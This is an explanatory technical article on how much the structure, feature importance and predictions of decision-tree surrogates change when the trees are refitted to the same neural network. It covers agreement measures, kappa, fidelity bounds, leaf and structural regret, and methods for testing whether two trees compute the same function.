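# Measuring whether refitted decision trees and rule sets keep the same structure

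## What a refit is and what can change in the tree

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of simple tests, each on one feature of the input, such as whether a patient is over 60 or whether a tumour has an irregular shape. A person can follow these tests from top to bottom, but can't do the same with a neural network, because its outputs come from thousands or billions of numerical weights acting together. One way to explain a network, in use since the 1990s, is to fit a decision tree to its outputs and read the tree instead. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), calls the opaque model the teacher and the readable one a surrogate. Here, a surrogate is always a decision tree or rule set fitted to a neural network's outputs to explain the network.

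A refit runs the same fitting procedure again on the same network, with a new sample of inputs, a new random seed, or both. The new tree may give almost the same outputs as the old one but use quite different tests. Anyone who took the old tree as an account of what the network does then has two different accounts of the same network. How much they differ depends on what one compares.

### Growing a tree from a network

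Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, describe the steps that most methods share. These methods draw a sample of inputs, run the network on each one, record its output as the label, and fit a tree to the labelled sample. The inputs need not be real cases. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, generated extra inputs by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fitted a mixture of bell curves to the data and drew inputs from that mixture. Because the network can label any input, the sample can be as large as computing time permits.

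The tree then grows one split at a time. At the start, the whole sample is in one node. The program tries every feature and every cut-off value, scores each candidate by how well it separates the labels, and keeps the best. It repeats the search in each of the two resulting nodes and never revises an earlier split, which is why the method is called greedy. A common score is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p², where the sum runs over the classes and p is the share of the node's sample in each class. A node with only one class has impurity 0.

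Suppose a network has two independent inputs, x1 and x2, each uniform between 0 and 1, and outputs class 1 when both are above 0.5 and class 0 otherwise. A quarter of the inputs are then class 1, so the impurity is 1 − (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.375. Cutting x1 at 0.5 leaves a low half that is all class 0 (impurity 0) and a high half that is evenly mixed (impurity 0.5). The average impurity is then 0.25, a drop of 0.125, and no other cut on x1 lowers it more. Cutting x2 at 0.5 lowers it by the same amount, so chance variation in the sample determines which cut comes first. Near-ties like this make tree growing sensitive to small changes. If the tree cuts x1 first, the low half needs no further cuts. Cutting the high half at x2 = 0.5 separates the classes completely, and growth stops.

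The result is test tree A, the standard of comparison from here on. It has two decision nodes, the points where an input meets a test, and the one at the top is the root. The test itself is a split. It compares one feature with a threshold, here 0.5 both times, and sends the input to the low side or the high side. A leaf is an end point, with no test and a fixed output. A has three leaves, and one can write it out as three rules:

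- if x1 ≤ 0.5, class 0
- if x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5, class 0
- if x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5, class 1

A rule is the unordered set of conditions on one path from root to leaf, plus the leaf's output. *ReasonX* (2026), a system for querying explanations, similarly treats a path as conditions joined by "and". If a path tests the same feature twice in the same direction, say x1 ≤ 3 and later x1 ≤ 1, the rule can omit the looser condition because the tighter one implies it.

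Each leaf also has a region, the set of inputs that reach it. If the inputs of A are drawn as a square, its regions are the left half, the lower right quarter and the upper right quarter. They cover the square without overlapping, so they form a partition. Any tree can be converted into a rule set with one rule per leaf. The reverse is not guaranteed, because some programs fit rules directly, and those rules can overlap and may need an order of priority.

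The last step is to check the tree against the network by measuring fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the network. For A and the tidy network above, fidelity is 100%, and it would also be 100% for a tree with x2 at the root. Craven and Shavlik examined at least 1,000 instances before choosing each split, capped their trees at 15 decision nodes, and measured fidelity between 85.7% and 95.9% on four tasks. Fidelity is separate from accuracy. On their heart-disease data, the tree matched the network on 94.1% of test cases but the true diagnosis on only 81.8%. Eshbaugh (2025) found in *Faithful to What?* that, for networks that predict quantities, several surrogates with high fidelity predicted the real outcome worse than a plain linear model trained directly on the data. High fidelity therefore shows only that a surrogate closely matches the network's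 outputs, not that it predicts the real outcome well or that a refit would give the same tree.

### One more patient, another tree

*Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning* (Dwyer and Holte, 2007) gives the clearest example of how much a tree can change. Dwyer and Holte used C4.5, a standard tree-growing program, to distinguish malignant lymphoma from metastases in records from lymphography, the imaging of the lymphatic system. They grew a tree from 106 randomly chosen cases, added one more case at random, and grew the tree again.

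The tree from 106 cases has 5 decision nodes and 8 leaves, and the tree from 107 has 9 and 13. Only one path from root to leaf makes the same set of tests in both. Dwyer (2007), in a master's thesis that shares the paper's title, prints the two trees in full, and the three tests on this path are in opposite order in the two trees. The smaller tree's root tests a count of lymph nodes, and the larger tree's root tests the type of change in the node. The smaller tree uses four of the 18 available features and the larger uses eight. (Dwyer's text gives three and seven, but each printed tree has one more.) People often treat features closer to the root as more important, and Dwyer remarks that a physician who saw only one of these trees would have a rather different view of what matters for the diagnosis depending on which one it was.

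To check whether the added patient was unusual, Dwyer added each of the 35 remaining cases in turn. Of the resulting trees, 27 differed from the original, and there were six distinct trees in all.

Dwyer and Holte fitted their trees directly to patient records, with no network involved, and they had only 106 records. Someone fitting a surrogate can have as many labelled inputs as they like, but Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, give some reason to doubt that this alone solves the problem. They held their teacher fixed, though it was a random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) rather than a neural network. They then fitted 100 trees, at most three splits deep, each to a fresh sample of 1,000 generated inputs. The most common structure appeared in 44 of the 100 trees on a mammography data set and in 11 of the 100 on a breast-cancer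 data set. These counts are generous, since Zhou and colleagues treated two trees as the same if they had the same feature at every position, even when the thresholds differed.

Larger samples helped a great deal. A selection procedure that enlarged the sample until the choice of structure settled, up to 100,000 inputs, raised the two figures to 100 and 94. Much of the instability in shallow trees therefore seems to come from having too few samples. It is less clear that this holds for deeper trees, since the number of possible structures grows very quickly with depth.

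### Same outputs or same form

Dwyer and Holte distinguish two kinds of stability. A fitting procedure has semantic stability if similar samples lead to trees that give similar outputs, and structural stability if similar samples lead to trees of similar form. They treat structural stability as the stronger condition because it implies semantic stability, while trees that give the same outputs may have very different forms.

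Structural stability implies semantic stability if the "form" being compared includes every threshold and leaf output. Under a looser definition, the implication can fail. Two trees may have the same features in the same positions, which counts as the same structure in the mammography experiment, and still give different outputs on many inputs because a threshold has moved or a leaf has changed its class.

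The obvious way to measure semantic stability is to compare outputs. For structural stability, Dwyer and Holte wrote in 2007 that there was "no consensus" on a measure, and researchers still use different ones. Bastani and colleagues count the positions at which two trees have the same feature and the same threshold. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (Rayegan, Li and Menzies, 2026) compares only the features, with more weight on those near the root. Two trees with the same features and slightly different thresholds would look quite different by Bastani's count and identical by the feature comparison.

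In practice, too, trees' predictions can become more stable without their structure doing so. Rayegan and colleagues fitted 20 trees to each of 127 software engineering data sets, changing the random seed each time. Better settings raised the number of test cases on which all 20 trees gave close predictions from 364 to 1,740, out of 12,700, but the similarity of the trees' structure barely changed. They conclude that structural instability mostly can't be fixed and doesn't need to be, because practitioners rely on the recommendation.

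This seems fair enough for someone who only wants the recommendation, but it is a weaker argument for surrogates, where the form of the tree is the explanation. *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018) distinguishes trees that replace the original model from trees that are supposed to reveal something about it. The first kind makes the predictions itself, so one can reasonably present it as the explanation of those predictions, even if its shape is partly due to chance. The second kind has to be reproducible.

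### Six small trees

Two refits can differ in the order of their splits, their thresholds, their features, the number of their leaves and the outputs at those leaves. The lymphography trees are a striking example because they differ in most of these at once, but that also makes them a poor test case, because a low score wouldn't show which difference caused it. Each of the test trees B to F is tree A with a single change.

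B reverses the order of the two splits, which also happens in real refits. In the mammography experiment, the structure found in 44% of the trees tests for an irregular shape and then for a circumscribed margin. Another structure, found in 18%, reverses those two tests. For any given pair of answers, both structures have the same third test.

In C, the threshold on x1 moves from 0.5 to 0.55. Small shifts like this are hard to avoid, because C4.5 places thresholds only at values that occur in its sample. Dwyer grew a tree from each of two random halves of a data set on types of glass, and both trees begin with the same four features in the same order. The first threshold, on aluminium content, is 1.38 in one tree and 1.41 in the other. On average, the thresholds for the four features differ by less than 3% of the feature's range.

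D replaces x1 with a third feature, x3, which equals x1 in all the data. Features are rarely exact copies of each other, but they are often close to it. The breast-cancer data, for example, include the radius, perimeter and area of the same cell nuclei, and Zhou, Xu and Hooker got some trees with radius at the root and others with perimeter.

E has an extra leaf because it splits A's first leaf on x2 at 0.5. Both halves predict class 0, so the split doesn't change the tree's predictions. A greedy program can still make this split if the network outputs class 1 on a few inputs in that region, and more often in one half than in the other. The split then makes the labels slightly purer, while class 0 remains the majority in both halves.

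F has the same splits as A, but the class of its first leaf is 1 instead of 0. A leaf normally takes the majority label of the inputs that reach it, so a new sample can change the leaf's class when the network's outputs for those inputs are almost evenly divided.

In the table, x1 and x2 are again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the arrow points to the class. Every measure from here on is tested by using it to compare A with each of the other five.

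| Tree | Rules | Change from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | x1 ≤ 0.5 → 0; x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5 → 0; x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5 → 1 | none |
| B | x2 ≤ 0.5 → 0; x2 > 0.5 and x1 ≤ 0.5 → 0; x2 > 0.5 and x1 > 0.5 → 1 | order of splits |
| C | x1 ≤ 0.55 → 0; x1 > 0.55 and x2 ≤ 0.5 → 0; x1 > 0.55 and x2 > 0.5 → 1 | threshold |
| D | x3 ≤ 0.5 → 0; x3 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5 → 0; x3 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5 → 1 | feature |
| E | x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5 → 0; x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 > 0.5 → 0; x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5 → 0; x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5 → 1 | number of leaves |
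| F | x1 ≤ 0.5 → 1; x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5 → 0; x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5 → 1 | leaf output |

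## Agreement in predictions

The simplest way to compare two refits is to run both on the same inputs and count how often their outputs match. Turney (1995), in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, made this a definition of stability after growing decision trees to predict low yield in a manufacturing process. The process engineers had good reasons to think that the causes of low yield stayed much the same over time, so when a new batch of data produced a radically different tree, they lost confidence in the trees, even accurate ones.

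Turney defines the agreement of two models f and g as the probability that they give the same output on an input x drawn from a stated reference distribution:

agree(f, g) = P(f(x) = g(x))

The stability of a fitting procedure is the expected agreement between two models it produces from separate samples of the same size. To estimate it, Turney splits the data randomly into two halves, fits a model to each, counts how often their predictions match on generated inputs, and averages over many splits. A surrogate doesn't require splitting, because the network can label a fresh sample for each refit.

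As Turney remarks, a learner that always gives the same output is perfectly stable. Stability is therefore only of interest together with accuracy or, for a surrogate, fidelity.

### Why Turney doesn't compare on the data

Turney's choice of reference distribution comes from the distinction in philosophical logic between a word's extension, the set of things it applies to, and its intension, or meaning. "Person" and "featherless biped" may have the same extension in someone's experience, but they differ in meaning, because a plucked chicken is a featherless biped and not a person. One suggestion, which Turney traces to Rudolf Carnap, is that a word's intension is its extension in all possible worlds. If so, one can estimate whether two models have the same meaning by comparing them on inputs from worlds other than the one that supplied the data. Turney draws these inputs uniformly from all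 combinations of feature values, which removes any correlation between the features.

Tree D tests x3 where A tests x1. The two features are equal throughout the data, so A and D agree on every input in it. If x1, x2 and x3 are instead drawn independently, both trees still output class 0 when x2 is at most 0.5. When x2 is above 0.5, they disagree if x1 and x3 are on opposite sides of 0.5, which happens half the time. They therefore disagree on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of inputs, and their agreement is 0.75. Turney describes this situation, in which chance in the sampling determines which of two highly correlated features C4.5 chooses, and a comparison on the original data can't detect the difference.

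For the other test trees, x3 does not affect the agreement. C differs from A only when x1 is between 0.5 and 0.55 and x2 is above 0.5, which is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 of inputs, so its agreement with A is 0.975. F gives the opposite output from A on the left half of the square, so its agreement is 0.5. B and E have an agreement of 1 with A, because neither reversing the splits nor adding a redundant one changes any output.

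Tree F thus gets the lowest score even though it has exactly the same splits as A, while B gets a perfect score despite its different root. Turney prefers agreement to measures of tree shape partly because it ignores differences in form. That makes sense if the engineers care only about what the rules imply, but is less convincing if they read the root as the most important cause.

### Inputs that the network may never meet

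The obvious objection is that independent draws can create impossible inputs, such as a cell nucleus in the breast-cancer data with a very large radius and a tiny perimeter. Most of the debate about this concerns other methods, which measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values across the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, point out that shuffling can produce retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A model has to extrapolate on such inputs, so its outputs there have little meaning. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) had already identified extrapolation by flexible models as a significant source of error in shuffling methods. On this view, the 0.75 for A and D is misleading, because the trees differ only on inputs that the network will never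 receive.

The reply is that a surrogate is supposed to explain the network, and the network has an output for every input, plausible or not. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that someone explaining a function wants to know what happens to the output when a feature is set to a new value, so the other features should be drawn from their overall distribution, not from the distribution they have when the feature takes that value. Artificial inputs have also been useful in research. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, note that neuroscientists used unnatural bar-like stimuli to learn how cells in the visual system respond, and that unnatural images exposed several weaknesses of neural networks.

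*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that whether explanations should break or keep the correlations between features depends on their purpose. For loan applicants, who want to know why a model made its prediction, explanations that broke the correlations were a better guide to changing that prediction. In a gene-expression experiment aimed at scientific discovery, explanations that kept the correlations recovered more of the true features from a sparse model. The paper still recommends being true to the model for most uses of explainable AI. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) responds that this preference is a value judgement that puts the model at the centre.

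The reply seems stronger for surrogates than it was in Turney's factory. Turney had only records, so he could not find out which tree was right on inputs that broke the correlation between two features. With a surrogate, one can run the network on those inputs. If the network does not use x3, A will match it on all independent inputs and D on only 0.75 of them. If the sample includes enough inputs with each feature drawn separately, as Craven and Shavlik drew them, refitting will probably not produce a tree like D. The objection still has some force if the network behaves erratically on impossible inputs. Two refits may then differ because of behaviour that is real but of no interest to the user.

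The inputs also don't have to be drawn from a uniform distribution. In an endnote, Turney calls the uniform distribution "one possible choice" and considers another that reverses the sign of every correlation in the data. This would separate correlated features even more sharply, but it is often impossible. If two features rise together and a third falls whenever they rise, no distribution can reverse all three relationships. A milder option is to draw each feature independently from its own distribution in the data. This also breaks the correlations, without making people aged 110 as common as people aged 40. For the test trees, this option is identical to uniform sampling because each feature is already uniform.

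Borgonovo and colleagues generate new inputs that preserve the dependence between features. This avoids impossible inputs, but it also hides the difference between A and D, since x3 would equal x1 in the new inputs as well. Even a strong but imperfect correlation hides most of the difference. In one of their examples, two uniform features have a correlation of 0.95, modelled with a Gaussian copula (a way of linking features through a bell-shaped joint distribution). If x1 and x3 were linked like this, they would be on opposite sides of 0.5 about 10% of the time, and A and D would agree on about 95% of inputs. Reporting agreement both on the data and on inputs with independently drawn features is therefore useful, because a large gap between the two suggests that the refits rely on different features from a correlated group.

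### Correcting for chance

An agreement of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks. A and D each output class 0 on three quarters of inputs, so they would often match even if they had nothing to do with each other. Two unrelated models with these class shares would both output class 1 on 0.25 × 0.25 of inputs and both output class 0 on 0.75 × 0.75, for a chance agreement of 0.625. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this level, as a share of the largest possible excess:

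kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For A and D, kappa is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove a result in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that helps interpret the values in between. If one model copies the other's output on some share of inputs and otherwise picks a class at random, with the same class shares as the other model, kappa equals the share of copied outputs. A and D therefore agree as often as they would if D copied A on a third of inputs and guessed this way on the rest. The copying is hypothetical, and A and D actually agree because they share the test on x2.

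The table gives the values for all five comparisons, with x1, x2 and x3 independent.

| Compared with A | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| C | 0.975 | 0.638 | 0.93 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.33 |
| E | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.20 |

Comparing A with F shows a weakness of kappa. A outputs class 1 on a quarter of inputs and F on three quarters, so they can agree on at most half of the inputs. They reach this maximum because F outputs class 1 everywhere that A does, yet kappa is only 0.20. Klein and colleagues warn that a difference in class shares limits how high kappa can go, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean that the outputs are unrelated.

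Rare classes can also make kappa misleading. Suppose a network outputs class 1 on 1% of inputs, and one refit is a single leaf that always outputs class 0. Its kappa with any refit that sometimes outputs class 1 is exactly 0, even if the two agree on 99% of inputs. If both refits are single leaves with the same class, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined. Reporting kappa with the plain agreement and the class shares is safer than reporting it alone.

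### What fidelity already guarantees

Kappa treats the two trees as if they might be unrelated, but refits have the same network in common. Suppose each surrogate departs from the network on at most a share e of inputs. Wherever the two surrogates disagree, they can't both match the network, so at least one of them departs from it. The inputs on which they disagree are therefore all among the inputs on which one or the other departs. If S and T are the surrogates and N is the network, then

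P(S ≠ T) ≤ P(S ≠ N) + P(T ≠ N) ≤ 2e

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove the same kind of bound for models that predict real outcomes. If the best model has error rate R and another model's error rate is at most R + ε, the two models give different predictions in at most 2R + ε of cases.

Two surrogates with a fidelity of 0.95 must therefore agree on at least 0.90 of inputs, whatever their structure. If they depart from the network independently, their expected agreement is almost the same. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of people and vision models, gives the calculation for two observers who are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors. They are both right on 0.95² of cases and both wrong on 0.05², which adds up to 0.905. An agreement of 0.91 between two such refits is about what their fidelity alone would produce,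 so it is little evidence of a stable explanation.

The bound cannot be tightened in general. Suppose the network outputs class 1 when x2 and the average of x1 and x3 are both above 0.5. A and D match it perfectly on the data, where x1 and x3 are equal. On independent inputs, each tree differs from the network on 0.125 of inputs, but never on the same ones, because the network matches both trees whenever they agree. A and D therefore disagree on 0.25 of inputs, exactly twice 0.125. Each has a fidelity of 0.875, but neither correctly describes the network, which uses both x1 and x3.

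The guarantee weakens quickly as fidelity falls. At Craven and Shavlik's lowest fidelity, 85.7%, two trees are only guaranteed to agree on at least 71.4% of cases. Marx and colleagues measured disagreement in practice on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people.

The bound also requires fidelity and agreement to be measured on the same reference distribution. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on test examples from the data, not on the inputs they generated. Measured this way, fidelity could be 100% for both A and D even if they agreed on only 75% of independent inputs.

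Agreement can be more informative if the chance correction is applied to whether each surrogate matches the network, instead of to its outputs. This is similar to the error consistency of Geirhos and colleagues, which is kappa calculated on whether each model is right or wrong. With two classes, two surrogates agree exactly when both match the network or both depart from it. If each has a fidelity of 0.95, chance agreement is 0.905, so an observed agreement of 0.95 gives a kappa of 0.47, and 0.91 gives only 0.05. A high kappa means that the refits tend to depart from the network on the same inputs. This would suggest that the cause is a limit they share, such as the maximum size of the tree, more than accidents of sampling.

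Models that agree on every prediction may still reach their outputs in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues compare two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same list but follow different steps. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 ways of summarising a random forest on 11 simulation settings and 67 benchmark data sets. For classification, a rule-extraction method called inTrees had the strongest overall benchmark performance. In the simulations, a different method, which selects the most typical tree from the forest, came closest to the forest's own use of features.

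### Leaf regret and structural regret

Counting exact matches works for classes but not for quantities or probabilities, which rarely match to the last decimal. Turney left open how to measure agreement for these. Rayegan and colleagues count the 20 trees as agreeing on a test case when the standard deviation of their predictions is less than 0.35 times that of the true scores in the data set. Raising this cut-off from 0.35 to 1 increases the number of agreements under their better settings from 1,740 to 8,360 of the 12,700 cases.

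Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, avoids a cut-off by using the variance of the predicted probabilities, and divides this variance into two parts. Each leaf predicts the share of class 1 among its training cases. Leaf regret is the variance of this share when the splits stay fixed and only the labels vary. For a leaf with n cases and a true probability p, it equals p(1 − p)/n. With 100 cases and p = 0.2, it is 0.0016, a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Structural regret is the variance added when a new sample also changes the splits and sends the same input to a different leaf. The total variance at an input is the average leaf regret plus the structural regret.

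To measure both parts, Cavus used three data sets, on bank marketing, home-equity loans and credit-card default in Taiwan. Cavus used logistic regression to assign each case a "true" probability, then drew 200 new sets of labels from these probabilities and grew a tree from each set.

| Data set | Leaf regret | Structural regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit | 0.000096 | 0.001473 | 15.3 |
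| Home-equity loans | 0.001511 | 0.010521 | 7.0 |
| Bank marketing | 0.000120 | 0.001520 | 12.7 |

The structural figures correspond to standard deviations of about 4 percentage points for Taiwan credit and bank marketing and 10 for home-equity loans. Changes in the splits account for most of the variation in predictions. The procedure Cavus gives for estimating structural regret refits the tree on resampled data and takes the variance of its predictions, which already includes some leaf noise. If the figures in the table include this noise, removing it would lower each ratio by about 1, which wouldn't change the conclusion.

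These trees learned from noisy labels, whereas a network normally gives the same output for the same input. Leaf regret can still arise in a surrogate, because a leaf with mixed labels will contain a different mix in each sample. But this regret shrinks in proportion to the number of inputs in the leaf, and the network can label as many inputs as the user wants.

Regret has a value at each input, so it can also identify the predictions that depend most on the sample. Cavus set aside the least stable predictions. On German credit data, recall (the share of actual positives that the tree classifies correctly) rose from 92% to 100% as more cases were set aside, but on several other data sets recall fell sharply towards zero.

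Structural regret measures predictions rather than structure. For trees that output 0 or 1, total regret is Turney's stability on a different scale. If refits output class 1 at some input with probability p, the variance of their outputs is p(1 − p), and two independent refits disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Stability is therefore 1 minus twice the average variance.

Suppose a fitting procedure produces A half the time and one of the other test trees the other half. If the other tree is B or E, both kinds of regret are zero everywhere. If it is D, they are zero on the data. If it is F, the variance is 0.25 on the left half of the square, and all of it is leaf regret because the splits are the same. Only C produces structural regret on the data, with a variance of 0.25 on the 2.5% of inputs where the moved threshold changes the output. A small shift in one threshold therefore counts as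 structural instability, but a different feature at the root does not.

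## Different trees that compute the same function

Trees A and B test x1 and x2 in opposite orders, but each outputs class 1 exactly when both features are above 0.5. They are predictively equivalent, meaning they give the same output on every possible input. A and E are also predictively equivalent. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) open *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* with the same pair as A and B, but with binary features. They say that a practitioner would typically use only one of the two trees, although both orders are equally justified.

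### What the order of the splits still changes

The order of the tests matters when inputs cost money. Suppose x1 comes from a scan that costs 10 and x2 from a questionnaire that costs 1. A always uses the scan and uses the questionnaire half the time, for an average cost of 10.5. B always uses the questionnaire and uses the scan half the time, for an average cost of 6. McTavish and colleagues assigned random costs to features and trained a program to find a low-cost order of tests for each tree. The average cost fell on all four of their main data sets, and the predictions stayed the same.

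The trees also behave differently when a value is missing. If x1 is missing and x2 is 0.3, someone following A can't get past the root, while B gives class 0 at once. A low x2 gives class 0 whatever x1 is. If each value is missing half the time, following the path in either tree gives an output for 37.5% of inputs, but the known values determine the output for 50%. The gap was larger on real data with half of all values missing, where McTavish and colleagues could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as someone following the path. A can also give every output that the known values determine if one follows both branches wherever a value is missing and checks that all the leaves reached have the same class.

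For explanation, the change in feature importance matters most. A common measure, Gini importance, adds up the drops in impurity from all the splits on a feature, weighting each by the share of inputs that reach the split. In A, the split on x1 lowers the impurity by 0.125. The split on x2 lowers it from 0.5 to 0 for half of the inputs, which contributes 0.25. So x2 is twice as important as x1 in A, and x1 is twice as important as x2 in B, even though the two features play the same role in the function. In both trees the root feature gets the lower score, although people usually treat it as the most important.

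The effect grows with the number of features. Suppose the output is 1 only when ten independent yes/no features, each "yes" half the time, are all "yes". A tree for this function tests the features one after another, and each gets twice the importance of the one before it, so the last gets 512 times the importance of the first. McTavish and colleagues fitted three equivalent trees to data of this kind, with two irrelevant features added, changing only the random seed. The importance of each feature varied widely between the trees, and some relevant features scored almost as low as the irrelevant ones.

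Measures that use only a tree's outputs don't have this problem. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by averaging what each one adds when its value becomes known. Only some versions of it use outputs alone, though McTavish and colleagues include SHAP among these measures. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) shows that the "path-dependent" version of TreeSHAP, a fast program for trees, can also depend on the tree's structure. It estimates the effect of an unknown feature from the share of the data that went each way at a split, so the order of the splits can matter.

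Suppose x1 and x2 are correlated, with both high in 40% of the data, both low in 40%, and only one high in the rest. For an input with both high, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.4, so the attributions to the two features must sum to 0.6. Path-dependent TreeSHAP assigns 0.45 to x1 and 0.15 to x2 in tree A, and the reverse in tree B. The "interventional" version, now the default, assigns 0.3 to each feature in both trees. The two versions agree if the features are independent.

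In Filom and colleagues' example, the two equivalent trees rank the features differently for at least 27% of the data. Their root splits have almost the same impurity, so a greedy program could easily produce either tree. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another pair of equivalent trees, whose leaves are also identical.

### Comparing formulas instead of trees

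McTavish and colleagues remove the order by turning each tree into a logical formula. They take the leaves with class 1, write each path as conditions joined by "and", and join the paths by "or". They then shorten the result with the Quine–McCluskey method, a procedure from the 1950s for simplifying logical formulas. It has two steps:

1. Find every shortest sufficient condition, called a prime implicant. This is a set of conditions that guarantees the output, but no longer does so if any one of them is dropped.
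2. Choose the smallest collection of these that covers every input with that output.

They do the same for class 0. In A, the class 0 leaves give "x1 low, or x1 high and x2 low". A low x2 is enough for class 0 by itself, so the formula shortens to "x1 low or x2 low". B starts with "x2 low, or x2 high and x1 low", and E with three paths, but both shorten to the same formula. For class 1, all three trees give "x1 high and x2 high". F gives "x1 low or x2 high" for class 1, so it computes a different function. McTavish and colleagues prove that two trees are predictively equivalent exactly when their minimal formulas match, provided the procedure always makes the same choice among equally short formulas.

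This requires turning each condition, such as x1 ≤ 0.5, into its own yes/no feature. These features are not independent, since x1 ≤ 0.5 implies x1 ≤ 0.55, as Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) note in *ArborEnum*. The simplification algorithm in the 2025 paper works through all combinations of yes and no, including impossible ones. For example, one tree might split only at 0.5, while another splits at 0.55 and then splits the low side at 0.5. If both predict class 0 only when x1 ≤ 0.5, they give the same output for every value of x1. The algorithm as published would apparently give them different formulas, so it may miss some equivalent pairs.

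### How many near-optimal trees are duplicates

To find out how common equivalent trees are, McTavish and colleagues listed all the nearly optimal trees for each data set, called the Rashomon set. They scored each tree by its error rate plus 0.01 per leaf, allowed at most three splits on a path, and kept every tree within 0.02 of the best score. The counts are averages over five subsets of each data set. The Coupon data set is about whether people accept a coupon, and the Wisconsin data set is about breast cancer.

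| Data set | All trees | Without redundant last splits | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Between 8% and 20% of the trees remain after merging. Most of the reduction comes from redundant splits like the one in E. Their number depends partly on the settings, since each one adds a penalty of only 0.01, so the best tree can gain two and stay in the set. Even without these splits, merging removes another 40% to 61% of the trees. On seven of eight further data sets, merging cut the total by at least half. The exception was a version of the iris data that had only two near-optimal trees.

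All of these counts depend on which thresholds the trees may use. Heile and colleagues found that allowing only a few thresholds per feature can miss many near-optimal trees. The counts also don't give the chance that two refits are equivalent, because a fitting procedure doesn't choose among the counted trees at random. Refits also seem to produce equivalent trees. In the mammography experiment, the two structures that differ only in the order of their first two tests account for 62 of the 100 refits. If their thresholds and leaf outputs match, all 62 trees compute the same function.

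Duplicates can bias any average over the list, because a function counts once for every tree that computes it. McTavish and colleagues tested this on the Rashomon Importance Distribution, which measures how important each feature is across the near-optimal trees for many resampled data sets. In an artificial example, x3 was a noisy copy of "x1 and x2", and the outcome was a noisy copy of x3, so only x3 mattered. The function "x1 and x2" can be written in two ways, as A and B show, so it can count twice where a single split on x3 counts once. Keeping one tree per function brought the estimated importance of all three features 22% to 23% closer to the truth.

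On real data, the correction shifted the importance of at least one feature by a statistically significant amount on every data set except that same version of the iris data. The largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions was only about 0.07 on COMPAS, but 0.23 on Dutch data about reoffending. Refits need a slightly different correction. How often each tree appears across refits reflects the fitting procedure, so it makes more sense to add up the counts of equivalent trees than to discard all but one.

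### A faster test with pairs of paths

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, object that finding a minimal formula is far harder than the problem requires. They construct a tree with r pairs of features and one further feature. Guaranteeing class 1 for a certain input requires fixing the last feature and one feature from each pair. With two choices per pair, there are at least 2^r shortest sufficient conditions, although the tree has only 6r + 3 nodes. The simplification software took 46 minutes on a tree with 39 nodes and had not finished after more than 41 hours on one with 45 nodes.

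This hardly affects the counts above, since a tree with at most three splits on a path has no more than seven splits. It could affect surrogates, which are often larger. McTavish and colleagues ran into the problem when they tried deeper trees in the experiment with missing values. On two data sets, the calculation did not finish within 12 hours, so they had to skip some of the simplification.

Their other objection is that a function can have several minimal formulas. Suppose the output is 1 unless three yes/no features x, y and z all have the same value. One minimal formula is "x and not y, or y and not z, or z and not x". Another is "y and not x, or z and not y, or x and not z". If the software returns one formula for the first of two equivalent trees and the other for the second, it will wrongly report that the trees differ.

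McTavish and colleagues avoid this by sorting the conditions and requiring the software to be deterministic. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that the proof is correct under those requirements, but object that nobody has formally guaranteed that the software meets them. This seems a minor worry in practice, since McTavish and colleagues checked the code and tested its results. Any such error would also only make the number of distinct functions look too high. Comparing the full lists of shortest sufficient conditions would remove the worry, because each function has only one such list, but the list can be exponentially long.

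Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's own test needs no formulas. It compares each path in one tree with every path in the other that gives a different output, and checks whether any input could satisfy the conditions on both. If such an input exists for any pair, the trees are not equivalent. Otherwise they are equivalent, because every input follows exactly one path in each tree.

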